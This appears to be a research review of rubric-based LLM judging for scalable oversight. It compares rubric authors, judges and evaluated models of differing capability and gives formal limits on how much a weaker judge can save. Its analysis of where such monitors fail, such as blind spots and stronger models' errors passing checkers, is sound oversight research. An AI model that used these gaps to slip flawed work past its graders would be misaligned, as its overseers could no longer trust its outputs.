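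*PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning with rubrics written by human experts, compared model grading with human grading. Two experts and several models graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. The two experts' agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement with the experts was 0.603 for the small model o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the experts rank above GPT-5 on these tasks, this is the ordering a > m > j, and the judge J applies the criteria about as well as a second expert would. This is evidence about s in the detection formula, but not about coverage.

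### How much does a better author help?

Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics for HealthBench conversations without seeing a reference answer, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set, with GPT-4o-mini as the usual judge. GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best result, 34.2%. Those from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-72B both gave 32.7%, o3-mini's 32.4%, Qwen-7B's 31.9% and Qwen-32B's 31.1%. GPT-4o stands out a little, but the order of the rest isn't a reliable guide to capability, since Qwen-7B's rubrics gave a better result than Qwen-32B's.

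Having a rubric at all mattered much more than who wrote it. In a closely related experiment, a model trained using the judge without a rubric scored 23.9%, compared with 31.1% for the model trained with the weakest author's rubrics. That 7.2-point gain is far bigger than the 2.6 points GPT-4o-mini showed in the earlier table, partly because these rubrics covered the same kind of conversation as the final test, which is itself scored by rubric. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to meet criteria common to rubrics. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because models trained on science rubrics also improved on GPQA Diamond, which isn't scored by rubric.

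*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) varied the rubric author more cleanly, with no training involved. Three successive versions of one model family wrote rubrics for RubricBench questions, and the same judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, used them to choose between two answers. The paper also tested its own method, RubricDuo, which gives the rubric author relevant criteria from 917 earlier human-written rubrics.

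| Author | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy with past human rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-flash | 45.53% | 55.03% |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 47.08% | 53.34% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 54.88% | 55.85% |

The judge scored 46.96% with no rubric, so the two older authors, working from the question alone, added nothing measurable. The newest added about 8 points, mainly because its rubrics matched 53% of the criteria in the human rubrics, against 40% for the middle author. But it also wrote many more criteria that matched nothing in the human rubrics, and only 29% of its criteria had a counterpart there. Some of the unmatched criteria may be valid, but any that aren't will lower the scores of good answers.

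When given past human rubrics, the oldest author model did as well as the newest did without them, and the spread between authors shrank from over 9 points to 2.5. The authors seem to have differed in how well they knew what people check for, and a weaker model can use that knowledge once it has it. Human rubrics for the actual questions still gave 75.11%, far above those from any of the models. The experiment shows the effect of making the author more capable, but it doesn't rank the authors against the models that wrote the answers.

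A poor rubric can be worse than none at this task too. *C2* (2026) had GPT-5 sort rubrics by quality for 300 pairs of answers. A judge based on Qwen3 was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 62.4% with randomly chosen rubrics, 74.7% with good ones and 49.3% with bad ones. GPT-5 knew which answer in each pair was preferred and rated each rubric partly on how well it separated that answer from the rejected one, so the 74.7% shouldn't be read as what a skilled author can achieve.

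### An answer key can pass for a stronger author

The same confusion can arise whenever a rubric author works from a reference answer. The trained model scored 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers and 35.9% when it wrote them with reference answers. That 3.5-point gain is slightly larger than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of Gunjal and colleagues' six rubric authors. It also put o3-mini ahead of GPT-4o, whose rubrics, written without references, led to a score of 34.2%. Anyone who saw only the 35.9% and 34.2% results would conclude that o3-mini is the more capable author.

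The bicarbonate rubric took its 150 mEq figure from the reference answer, so it would have looked just as expert if GPT-4o could not have given a safe dose without that answer. This matters most for problems that nobody has solved, which are the kind of work oversight is meant to reach. A has no reference answer for those problems, so the rubric has to rely on A's own knowledge.

If the reference answer supplies so much, the author may not need to write a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by giving the judge the reference answer in place of a rubric. The model trained this way scored 31.7%, compared with 32.0% when o3-mini wrote the rubric without seeing the answer. The paper describes even its weakest rubric-based result as significantly better than judging by the reference alone, but the margin is 0.3 points. Training with a rubric written from the reference gave 35.9%, so the author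 added about 4 points by turning the answer into separate checks. Physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%.

Lin found no such benefit. On the twelve examination questions, the judges agreed as well when given only the official answer as when given the full rubric. When they were given neither, even the official answers scored only 0.957.

The finding that detailed criteria are redundant rests on limited evidence. Only five of the twelve questions separated the candidates' answers much. Three of the twelve were essays with no official answer, so when Lin removed their criteria, the judge had nothing to mark against. The kind of question probably explains the rest of the disagreement with Gunjal and colleagues. An examination question often has one right answer that a judge can use for direct comparison, but a good reply to a worried patient can take many forms, and a single sample doesn't show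 which parts are essential.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how far a correct answer can lift a weak judge. Financial analysts marked answers by six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Five of the models then marked the same answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written or corrected by a person. Agreement with the analysts, again on Cohen's kappa, was:

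| Judge and task | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, marking one answer | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, marking one answer | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, choosing between two | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

When grading one answer at a time, the small model scored 0.63 with a human reference, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with a reference it wrote itself. The small model scored lower than GPT-4o when choosing between two answers (0.56 compared with 0.64), though the error ranges overlap. A good reference can therefore make up for a large difference in capability, but not on every task.

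A human reference helped GPT-4o most as a judge on questions it could not answer itself. The reference raised the judge's agreement on single answers from 0.24 to 0.67 where GPT-4o had got the question wrong, but only from 0.52 to 0.59 where it had got the question right. A reference that GPT-4o wrote itself was of little use on the questions it got wrong, because the judge was then comparing answers with its own mistake.

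Those references were good because they were correct, not because people wrote them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues compared human references with GPT-4o references that people had confirmed to be correct. Agreement was 0.69 when judges used the human references and 0.61 when they used the GPT-4o ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. References that people had deliberately made wrong lowered agreement to 0.21, below the 0.46 with no reference, although judges occasionally detected the error and overruled it. GPT-4o can therefore look like a much better author once someone has removed its wrong answers. Those wrong answers are easy to overlook. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references they checked in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were incorrect or inconsistent.

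### Does the judge oversee, or only pass on the author's view?

These results can be read as real oversight by J or as a cheap copy of A's verdict. Telling the two apart requires the comparison with A grading the answers itself, which few experiments include:

| Study | Same judge without the rubric or reference? | Author grading without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | yes | no |
| Deng and colleagues | yes | no |
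| Lin | yes, on twelve questions | no, the author graded only with the rubric |
| Krumdick and colleagues | yes | only where a judge wrote its own reference |

Gunjal and colleagues could have filled the gap with one more training run, in which GPT-4o rates the answers itself, using the same reference answers it had when it wrote the rubrics. If the resulting model matched the one trained by GPT-4o-mini with the rubric, delegating the grading would have saved money without changing the trained model's performance. If it performed better, the rubric would have failed to pass some of A's knowledge to J. If it performed worse, the written criteria would have improved on A's own reading of the answers.

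Several findings favour the reading that a rubric is a cheaper copy of its author's judgment. In Lin's experiment, changing the judge made almost no difference, as one would expect if the boards had already done the judging when they wrote their answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the analysts who set the correct marks had the human references, so a judge given the same references was partly repeating their work. Xie and colleagues' best small judges had learned directly from a larger model's verdicts.

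J does contribute some understanding, because it has to recognise when an answer worded differently from the reference is also right. When Krumdick and colleagues replaced the judge with software that picks whichever of two answers is more similar to the human reference, the best such method reached 0.38, while the model judges with the same reference ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. But J's skill at applying a standard gives no reason to think that it would notice a fault that the author had missed.

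*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) provides the best evidence that a rubric can improve on its author's direct judgment. It tested how well models predict human preferences between generated images. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 75.9% of the time when it judged directly and 79.2% when it first wrote a rubric and then applied it. The same knowledge was available in both cases, so the extra 3.3 points must come from writing out the criteria and working through them. With rubrics written by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, Gemini reached 77.5%, about half of that gain. With GPT-5's rubrics, it reached 78.3%.

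In that test the judge was always Gemini, which is at least as capable as any of the authors. If a cheap, weaker judge using Gemini's rubrics also scored above 75.9%, it would outperform the stronger model reading without a rubric, so the rubric would improve oversight as well as save money. Until someone runs that comparison, it is safer to assume that when a > m, the verdict is about as reliable as the author's own, minus any errors J makes.

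## Can a model write useful rubrics for answers at its own level?

A rubric author stronger than the evaluated model M can write knowledge into the rubric that M lacks. When the two are equally capable (a = m), and especially when they are the same model, the author has no extra knowledge to add. Its rubric can then add oversight only if stating what a good answer needs is easier than producing one, or if the author has material that M did not have.

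Stating what a good answer should contain is probably easier than writing one. A model answering the bicarbonate question has to recall the formula, do the arithmetic, choose a dose and write the answer, and it can overlook the danger. Asked only what a safe answer should contain, the same model may well write "warns against correcting too fast". A criterion can also specify a check without giving the result. A rubric author could require a dose well below the calculated total without knowing that 150 mEq is the right figure. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, rubrics written by Qwen-7B, a model at the same level as the one being trained, produced most of the gain that GPT-4o's rubrics did.

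M may instead have recommended 780 mEq because it lacks the knowledge that rapid correction is dangerous. M will then also leave the danger out of its rubric, and a judge that follows the rubric will pass the answer.

How many of M's flaws its own rubric can catch depends largely on whether they are slips or blind spots. Suppose a good answer has to make ten points. M never thinks of one of them (a blind spot) and forgets each of the other nine 10% of the time (slips). Its average answer omits 1.9 points, more than half of which is due to the blind spot. If M also writes the rubric, forgetting points at the same rate but independently, the rubric will contain 8.1 of the ten points on average but catch only 0.81 of the 1.9 omissions, a coverage of 43%. Pooling many such rubrics could not raise coverage above 47%, because all of them would miss the blind spot. Since the flaws in a model's answers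 come disproportionately from what it doesn't know, a rubric written by an equally capable model will cover those flaws less completely than it covers the subject.

### From critiques to criteria

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) studied a closely related question. It compared three abilities in the same model: generating an answer, discriminating between better and worse answers, and critiquing an answer, which means saying in words what is wrong with it. The critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, and larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques. A rubric author has a harder job than a critic in one respect, because it has to describe flaws before they appear in an answer.

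*RubricBench* offers a more recent measurement of the gap between using criteria and writing them. The table gives the percentage of the benchmark's 1,147 hard pairs in which each judge chose the better answer. The judges wrote their own rubrics from the question alone:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
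| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |

GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, beats Gemini-3-Pro by 13 points when GPT-4o-mini uses a human-written rubric and Gemini uses its own. All seven judges can use good criteria, but none writes criteria nearly as good as the human ones.

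The first five judges gained between 1.6 and 4.4 points from their own rubrics. With 1,147 pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so any one of these gains could be noise, though all five judges improved. The other two judges gained more, but they started below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The judges started so low because the benchmark selects pairs that mislead judges. In many, the rejected answer is at least 50% longer than the preferred one, has better formatting, or sounds more confident. Any rubric that draws a misled judge's attention away from length and polish will push the judge's accuracy back towards 50%, whatever its criteria are. This effect alone could account for about 11 of DeepSeek's 19 points. On ordinary pairs the judges would start higher, and both kinds of rubric would probably add less.

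The experiment also doesn't quite test a = m. The author and judge are the same model in the middle column, but the answers come from preference benchmarks published in 2024 and 2025, so the newest authors are probably more capable than many of the models that wrote the answers. An author at M's own level might do worse.

### What the models leave out

*RubricBench* also compared model-written criteria with human ones. Five published methods of writing rubrics with a model recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. The benchmark calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because two criteria counted as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. The model that did the matching agreed with people on 79% of a sample. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion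 was to the request, it gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The human criteria that the methods missed matter more than the unmatched ones they added, most of which are probably harmless and some of which may be useful.

Many of these concern the request itself, as with the converter program that nobody could build as specified. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model-written one checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% beat one that asked. The gap was widest on safety questions, where Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% of the time with human ones.

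The prompt, rather than ignorance, may explain those safety figures. It asks the rubric author for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the user's instruction. An author that follows this prompt will write a rubric that requires the harmful details because the user requested them, even if it would refuse the same request itself. The rubric would then leave out knowledge the model has, as in the 2022 study, and a better prompt might recover some of it.

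A small experiment on 100 of the pairs separates the author's share of the trouble from the judge's. Two people and Gemini each chose between the answers, using rubrics from either source:

| Who judged | With Gemini's rubrics | With human rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 92% |
| Gemini | 54% | 83% |

Even careful human readers could do little with Gemini's criteria. Replacing the model judge with people raises accuracy by 7 to 9 points, while replacing Gemini's criteria with human ones raises it by 29 to 31.

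Some errors still come from the judge. With human rubrics, the best model judges level off near 85% on the full benchmark, and some of their mistakes are failures to apply the rubric. In one case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the judge counted how many criteria each answer met and ignored that one of the unmet criteria was essential.

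The human rubrics had advantages besides their authors' ability. Two annotators drafted each one independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only what they agreed on. The benchmark's team also tested some of the rubrics on sample answers. A model that writes its criteria in one pass skips these steps, so the gap of 22 to 28 points reflects effort as well as skill. The criteria also had to predict human preferences, which gives human authors an advantage on matters of taste but little on questions such as whether a program can exist.

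### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A model may not apply its own criteria more reliably than someone else's. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write general criteria for four kinds of text and then score texts with them. They conclude that models interpret their own criteria best, but their agreement figures give little support to this. The scores a model gave with and without worked examples agreed more under the human criteria in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and more under the model's own criteria in only five.

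Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with itself 92% of the time when it scored summaries of biomedical papers using its own criteria. When it used the human criteria for those summaries, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at only 0.14 without examples and 0.30 with them. For everyday dialogue, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.82. The 92% and the correlations come from different criteria, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a model can score specialised work very consistently and still be wrong about which work is good.

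Results on the biomedical summaries were worse when a different model applied the criteria. Siro and colleagues had all five models score the summaries with GPT-4o's or Llama's criteria, and agreement between the models was close to zero on several criteria. On dialogue, agreement was mostly moderate to good. A judge that cannot tell which statements are accurate gets little help from a criterion such as "accuracy", and a rubric author of the same ability may be unable to make it more specific.

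### More attempts

If slips caused most of the trouble, an equal author could make up for them by trying again. *RubricBench* tested this by sampling more rubrics for each question. GPT-4o-mini went from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Letting the models revise their rubrics over several rounds didn't help either. These results would be expected if the missing criteria are mostly blind spots, but also if each new rubric added as many bad criteria as good ones.

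Writing criteria down seems to help a little, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the study of preferences between images. The benefit seems to come from the first attempt, and giving the same author more computation but no new information has not added to it.

### Example answers

Shen and colleagues tested the case where all three parties are the same model. Both answers in each of their 350 JudgeBench pairs came from GPT-4o, which also wrote the rubrics and judged. Rubrics written from the question alone made it a worse judge than it was with none. The same happened with Llama-3.1-405B as author and judge, and on PPE, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers:

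| Author and judge | Test | No rubric | Rubric from the question | Rubric with sample answers | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 55.6 | 42.9 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | PPE | 67.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | JudgeBench | 57.4 | 41.5 | 56.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | PPE | 66.9 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 70.9 |

Letting the rubric author read eight sample answers first removes most of the damage. The judge still does slightly worse than with no rubric in three of the four rows; the exception is the row where it jumps to 66.8%. Only the full method, which also splits, filters and reweights the criteria, beats judging without a rubric in every row.

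The gain depended heavily on which model wrote the samples. Four of the eight came from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and generally stronger model. The full method reached 62.3% on JudgeBench when every sample came from GPT-4o, and 72.4% when every sample came from Gemini. GPT-4o working from its own answers therefore gained 6.7 points over no rubric, or about 23 of the 350 pairs. Most of the remaining 11 points of the gain depended on seeing another model's answers.

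This makes sense if the author finds criteria by comparing answers. If GPT-4o makes a mistake in only one of two answers, the author can turn that difference into a criterion. But the two answers won't differ on a point that GPT-4o never raises. Gemini's answers may include that point, and then GPT-4o only has to recognise that it is worth making. Answers from a weaker model don't seem to help in the same way, as adding Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GPT-4o's gave 60.3%.

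The method also relies on outside knowledge of which model is better. It discards any criterion that favours a small Llama model's answers over GPT-4o's. This filter couldn't be used with two models of equal ability, because neither could be presumed better.

### A source text

An author can also know more than M about a particular question because it can see a document that M can't. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, train itself. In the medical version, the model reads an article, writes a question based on it, and generates up to 32 answers without the article. It then uses the article to write a rubric of at most five criteria, and scores the answers. Training makes the best-scoring answer more likely and the worst-scoring one less likely. The model's score on 500 HealthBench conversations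 rose from 26.7% to 29.6%.

A stronger grader should have improved on this, but it didn't. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics and applied them in Qwen's place, the trained model did about as well as before. Huang and colleagues explain that training used only the top and bottom answers to each question, and Qwen could already tell those two apart. They checked this against the order in which GPT-4o-mini would have put the same two answers:

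| Who graded | Top answer at least as good as the bottom one |
|---|---|
| Qwen, without the article | 82.0% |
| Qwen, with the article | 85.1% |
| Qwen, with GPT-4o-mini's rubrics | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with Qwen's rubrics | 93.1% |

They expect a stronger grader to make more difference in training methods that learn from every answer and not just the two extremes.

The explanation is plausible, but the numbers somewhat overstate Qwen's performance because ties count as correct and GPT-4o-mini, which sets the standard, also takes part in the last two rows. Qwen was right in 79.1% of cases when the standard was the physicians' own HealthBench rubrics, this time with no article to consult.

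Finding the best and worst of 32 answers is much easier than deciding whether one answer is safe, which is often what oversight requires. Across all the answers, the correlation between Qwen's ranking and GPT-4o-mini's was only 0.34. Qwen was also more lenient, giving the higher score 56% of the time and the lower score 23% of the time when both models scored the same answer on the same rubric. An author and judge at the evaluated model's own level may be good enough to supply training examples but not to approve a single treatment recommendation.

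The article helped only a little. It raised the accuracy in the table by 3 points, and withholding it from the rubric writer lowered the trained model's final score only to about 29%, a difference within the error range. Scoring with the article but without any rubric was also only slightly worse. GPT-4.1-mini found nothing wrong with 85% of Qwen's criteria, but that figure doesn't account for criteria Qwen left out.

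### Human criteria and human direction

Of the five rubric-writing methods in *RubricBench*, CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria chosen by people, had the highest recall of human criteria. Its recall was 53.8%, compared with 47.5% for the next best. But with DeepSeek as both rubric author and judge, judgments were less accurate with CheckEval's rubrics (53.8%) than with those of OpenRubric (57.8%), which doesn't start from human-chosen criteria.

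Human criteria written for the actual question are far more valuable. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the full human rubric, and 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 64.5% and 46.7%. A person with a few minutes for each question would do more good by writing down two things the answer must get right than by approving a model's list of fifteen.

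Human direction can also change which questions a model is able to set and grade. In an experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote tests of research skill with their grading criteria, attempted them alongside a weaker model, graded the answers, and reviewed the quality of the tests. When it chose the subject itself, it scored about 90 out of 100 on the resulting test. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in making the test, scored 98.

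Li and colleagues then had a person ask, in one sentence, for a test of whether authors' rebuttals resolve their reviewers' objections. Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the resulting test, hardly lower than before. When given a detailed specification and a set of chosen sources, it produced a test on which it scored only 43.5 and Opus 5 scored 65.9. The sources included public review threads with the reviewers' later replies, so Muse Spark could read how a dispute had ended. This probably explains how it could write questions that it got wrong when it had to work out the answer itself.

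The experiment is small, with ten tasks in each test and a single unaided run on a different subject. The specification and the sources were provided together, so their effects can't be separated. A low score could also mean that the tasks were faulty, and Muse Spark both wrote and approved them. It did catch some real faults when reviewing its own work, including evidence files that gave away the answers. This is weak evidence that a model can recognise mistakes it failed to avoid.

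A rubric author that is only as capable as M benefits most from a few human-written criteria for the specific question and from answers by a different, capable model. A source text helps if it contains the answer, but only slightly if it is general background. Extra computation alone has barely helped. The additions that work all give the author information it didn't already have, so it is no longer M's equal on that question. Without such information, it is safest to assume that the rubric will catch M's careless mistakes but miss the errors M would not recognize.

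## What can an author weaker than the evaluated model still demand?

When M is the most capable of the three (m > a ≥ j), a difference between its answer and A's may mean that A is wrong. A may be unable to solve the task, but it can still write useful criteria if J can check them without knowing the right answer. For example, J can check whether a program passes its tests even if neither A nor J could have written the program.

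### Criteria that are easier to check than to meet

| Criterion | What J needs to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program passes the supplied tests | a computer to run it on | it fails on a case that no test covers |
| The cited source supports the claim | the source | the source is mistaken, or better sources disagree |
| The plan keeps to the stated budget and deadline | the request | it breaks a limit that the user never mentioned |
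| Each step follows from the one before | the working | the first step is wrong and the rest follow from it |

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly lists false claims that are easy to detect: those that violate syntax, arithmetic or a formal specification, or contradict cited evidence or well-indexed facts. It also notes that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. For instance, deciding whether a diagnosis is right can take as much medical knowledge as making it.

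Other criteria state the author's own answer, such as "recommends about 150 mEq". These are also easy to check, but the verdict is only as reliable as the author's answer.

A weak author that avoided such criteria could still require the bicarbonate answer to show its arithmetic and use the patient's figures accurately. The dangerous 780 mEq answer does both, so it would get full marks. The criteria that exposed it all relied on medical knowledge. A rubric that leaves out the author's own opinions fails fewer good answers (a lower q in the detection formula) but also covers fewer flaws (a lower c).

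Some of these checks also catch less as M improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models checked answers written by 15 models. Weak models' wrong answers often contradicted themselves, so they were easy to reject. Strong models tended to carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the solution, and the checkers accepted the solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in frontier mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models. Sonnet 4 could not identify the stronger models' errors, though this was partly because it marked most steps as correct regardless of which model had written them.

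A check that runs outside the judge doesn't have this weakness. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which improves rubrics by having a model compare pairs of answers, acknowledges that the model may misjudge complex code and suggests running the code. A test result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks, but it covers only the cases someone thought to test.

### How a rubric can fail the better answer

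Suppose a user has to move six crates in as few vans as possible. Two crates weigh 400 kg, four weigh 300 kg, and each van can carry 1,000 kg. A loads the heaviest crates first, so the two 400 kg crates go in one van and three of the others in a second, and the last crate needs a third van. M puts one 400 kg crate and two 300 kg crates in each of two vans, which fills both exactly. A has written this rubric from its own solution:

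| Criterion | Weight | Three vans (A's answer) | Two vans (M's answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns every crate to exactly one van | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loads no van above 1,000 kg | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Puts the two heaviest crates in the same van | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Concludes that three vans are needed | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.47 |

J applies every criterion correctly, but the better answer gets less than half the marks. The last two criteria describe A's solution instead of the user's request.

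A could replace them with "uses no more than three vans", which makes its own answer the minimum standard. M's answer would then pass, but it would score no higher than A's. A better replacement is "shows that fewer vans would not be enough". M can meet this by pointing out that the crates weigh 2,000 kg in total, which is too much for one van, and J can confirm it with one addition. The three-van answer can't meet it, because the claim would be false. A's own answer would therefore lose marks, even though A didn't know that two vans could do the job. This works only when a good answer can include a short proof, which a treatment recommendation usually can't.

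Answers from other models can also expose a bad criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues adapt Shen and colleagues' filter, which discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers. They also choose the best of five draft rubrics using the gap in pass rates between stronger and weaker models, which they call the strong–weak edge. The criterion "Concludes that three vans are needed" would probably have a negative edge, because weaker models are more likely to stop at three.

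This filter has a serious drawback for oversight because it relies on the assumption that the stronger model is better on every point. If the stronger model hides doubtful assumptions more often than the weaker one, a criterion that catches this will also have a negative edge. The filter would then delete one of the few criteria that can catch a fault specific to the stronger model.

### A limit on what a weaker judge can save

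Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied how far a cheap judge can replace expert labels when the aim is to measure how often M is right. Each answer has a true verdict s, which is expensive to obtain, and a cheap verdict s̃ from the judge, both either 0 or 1. An average of J's verdicts alone may be badly off. A debiasing method corrects it by collecting true verdicts on n answers and measuring J's error there:

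$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

The first term is J's average verdict on N other answers, and the second is the correction. The best version of the method takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain average of the n true verdicts.

The main result is that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers, no debiasing method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. If measuring the model takes 1,000 expert labels without a judge, it will still take at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge adds.

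The theorem assumes that verdicts are yes-or-no, answers are sampled uniformly at random, the estimate is unbiased, and J's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 0.5 but no higher than M's score. The last assumption uses this rate to measure J's capability, which is reasonable only if judging the task is about as hard as doing it.

The proof has two steps. J's verdicts can only help to the extent that they predict the true ones, which their correlation ρ measures. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that J's verdicts can stretch the true labels by a factor of at most

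$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then show that ρ² cannot exceed ½, by checking every way in which J's errors could fall on right and wrong answers. If J agrees with the truth at a rate x above two thirds, ρ² is highest when J errs only on right answers and x equals M's accuracy. Then ρ² = (2x − 1)/(2x), which approaches ½ as x approaches 1.

Suppose M gets 90 of 100 answers right and J judges 90 of the 100 correctly. At best, J rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so about 556 true labels are enough where 1,000 would otherwise be needed. If J instead rejects 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones, its accuracy is still 90%, but the factor falls to 1.25. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts reached two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama2-7B.

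The problem is even worse when criteria encode the author's own answers. Suppose that several models answer yes-or-no questions, and that each gets right everything the rubric's author gets right and more. If the author's answers serve as the key, the models are ranked exactly backwards, because each additional correct answer is marked wrong. Adding the judge's verdicts to a set of true labels is then worth, at most, having 1.125 times as many true labels. Real models don't improve so neatly, but the ranking was still badly distorted when Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate, to rank the ten best models on MMLU.

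The theorem limits estimates of M's average score, which is a different aim from catching particular flaws. In the best case above, an expert who reviewed J's 20 rejections would have found all 10 wrong answers. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies similar policies, which use a weak checker's score to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it or pass it to a stronger checker. It notes that a weak checker can be well calibrated and still uninformative. If 90% of answers are right and J gives each one a 90% chance of being right, its scores are accurate on average but don't help decide which answers the expert should read.

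### Can a third party's rubric escape the limit?

The proof makes no assumption about how J reaches its verdicts, so the limit also applies to a judge with a rubric. A rubric can raise the limit only by bringing J's agreement with the truth above M's score. Dorner and colleagues also prove that if J makes ε times as many errors as M, with ε below 1, the limit is 2/ε. Suppose M is right 80% of the time and a rubric raises J's agreement to 95%. J then makes a quarter as many errors as M, and the limit rises from 2 to 8. If a newer M is right 96% of the time and J's agreement stays at 95%, the limit is 2 again.

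A third party that knows more than M could provide such a rubric, as human reference answers did for small judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study. An author weaker than M can provide one only by using criteria that are easier to check than to meet, and Dorner and colleagues name tasks with this property as an exception to their result. If the rubric encodes a weak author's answers, J's agreement with the truth will tend to stay near the author's accuracy, which is below M's.

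Even with a good rubric, someone needs true labels to find out whether J's agreement exceeds M's score. If an expert has to write the rubric, it saves work mainly when it is used for many models, whereas the theorem concerns the number of labels needed for one model at a time.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

A judge that is good enough today may do worse on the next model's answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The main dataset was DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, of which the older models solved 17–26% and the newer ones 42–50%. In each test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer by the same model, once in each order. It had to pick the right answer both times, so random guessing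 would score about 25%.

The table gives accuracy on problems that the judges had not seen in training, for the recipe that combined both of the study's training methods:

| Judge | No training: older → newer answers | Trained on older answers: older → newer answers | Trained on newer answers: newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 → 27.8 | 58.5 → 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 → 29.1 | 56.7 → 53.3 | 60.9 |
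| Mistral-24B | 40.8 → 38.0 | 71.4 → 65.2 | 71.1 |

Across all three training recipes, judges trained on older answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when judging newer ones. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies more on knowledge, they lost 0.1 to 1.8 points.

Outdated training data may not be the main cause, because on DeepScaleR the trained judges lost 3.6 points on average and the same models without any training lost 3.5. The stronger models' mistakes seem to be harder to recognise, as in *Variation in Verification*.

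Training new judges on the newer answers helped in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Giving old judges extra training on those answers helped much less. With one recipe, the extra training gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three judges, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for training new ones. Both methods used known correct answers, which a weak author wouldn't have for problems that only M can solve.

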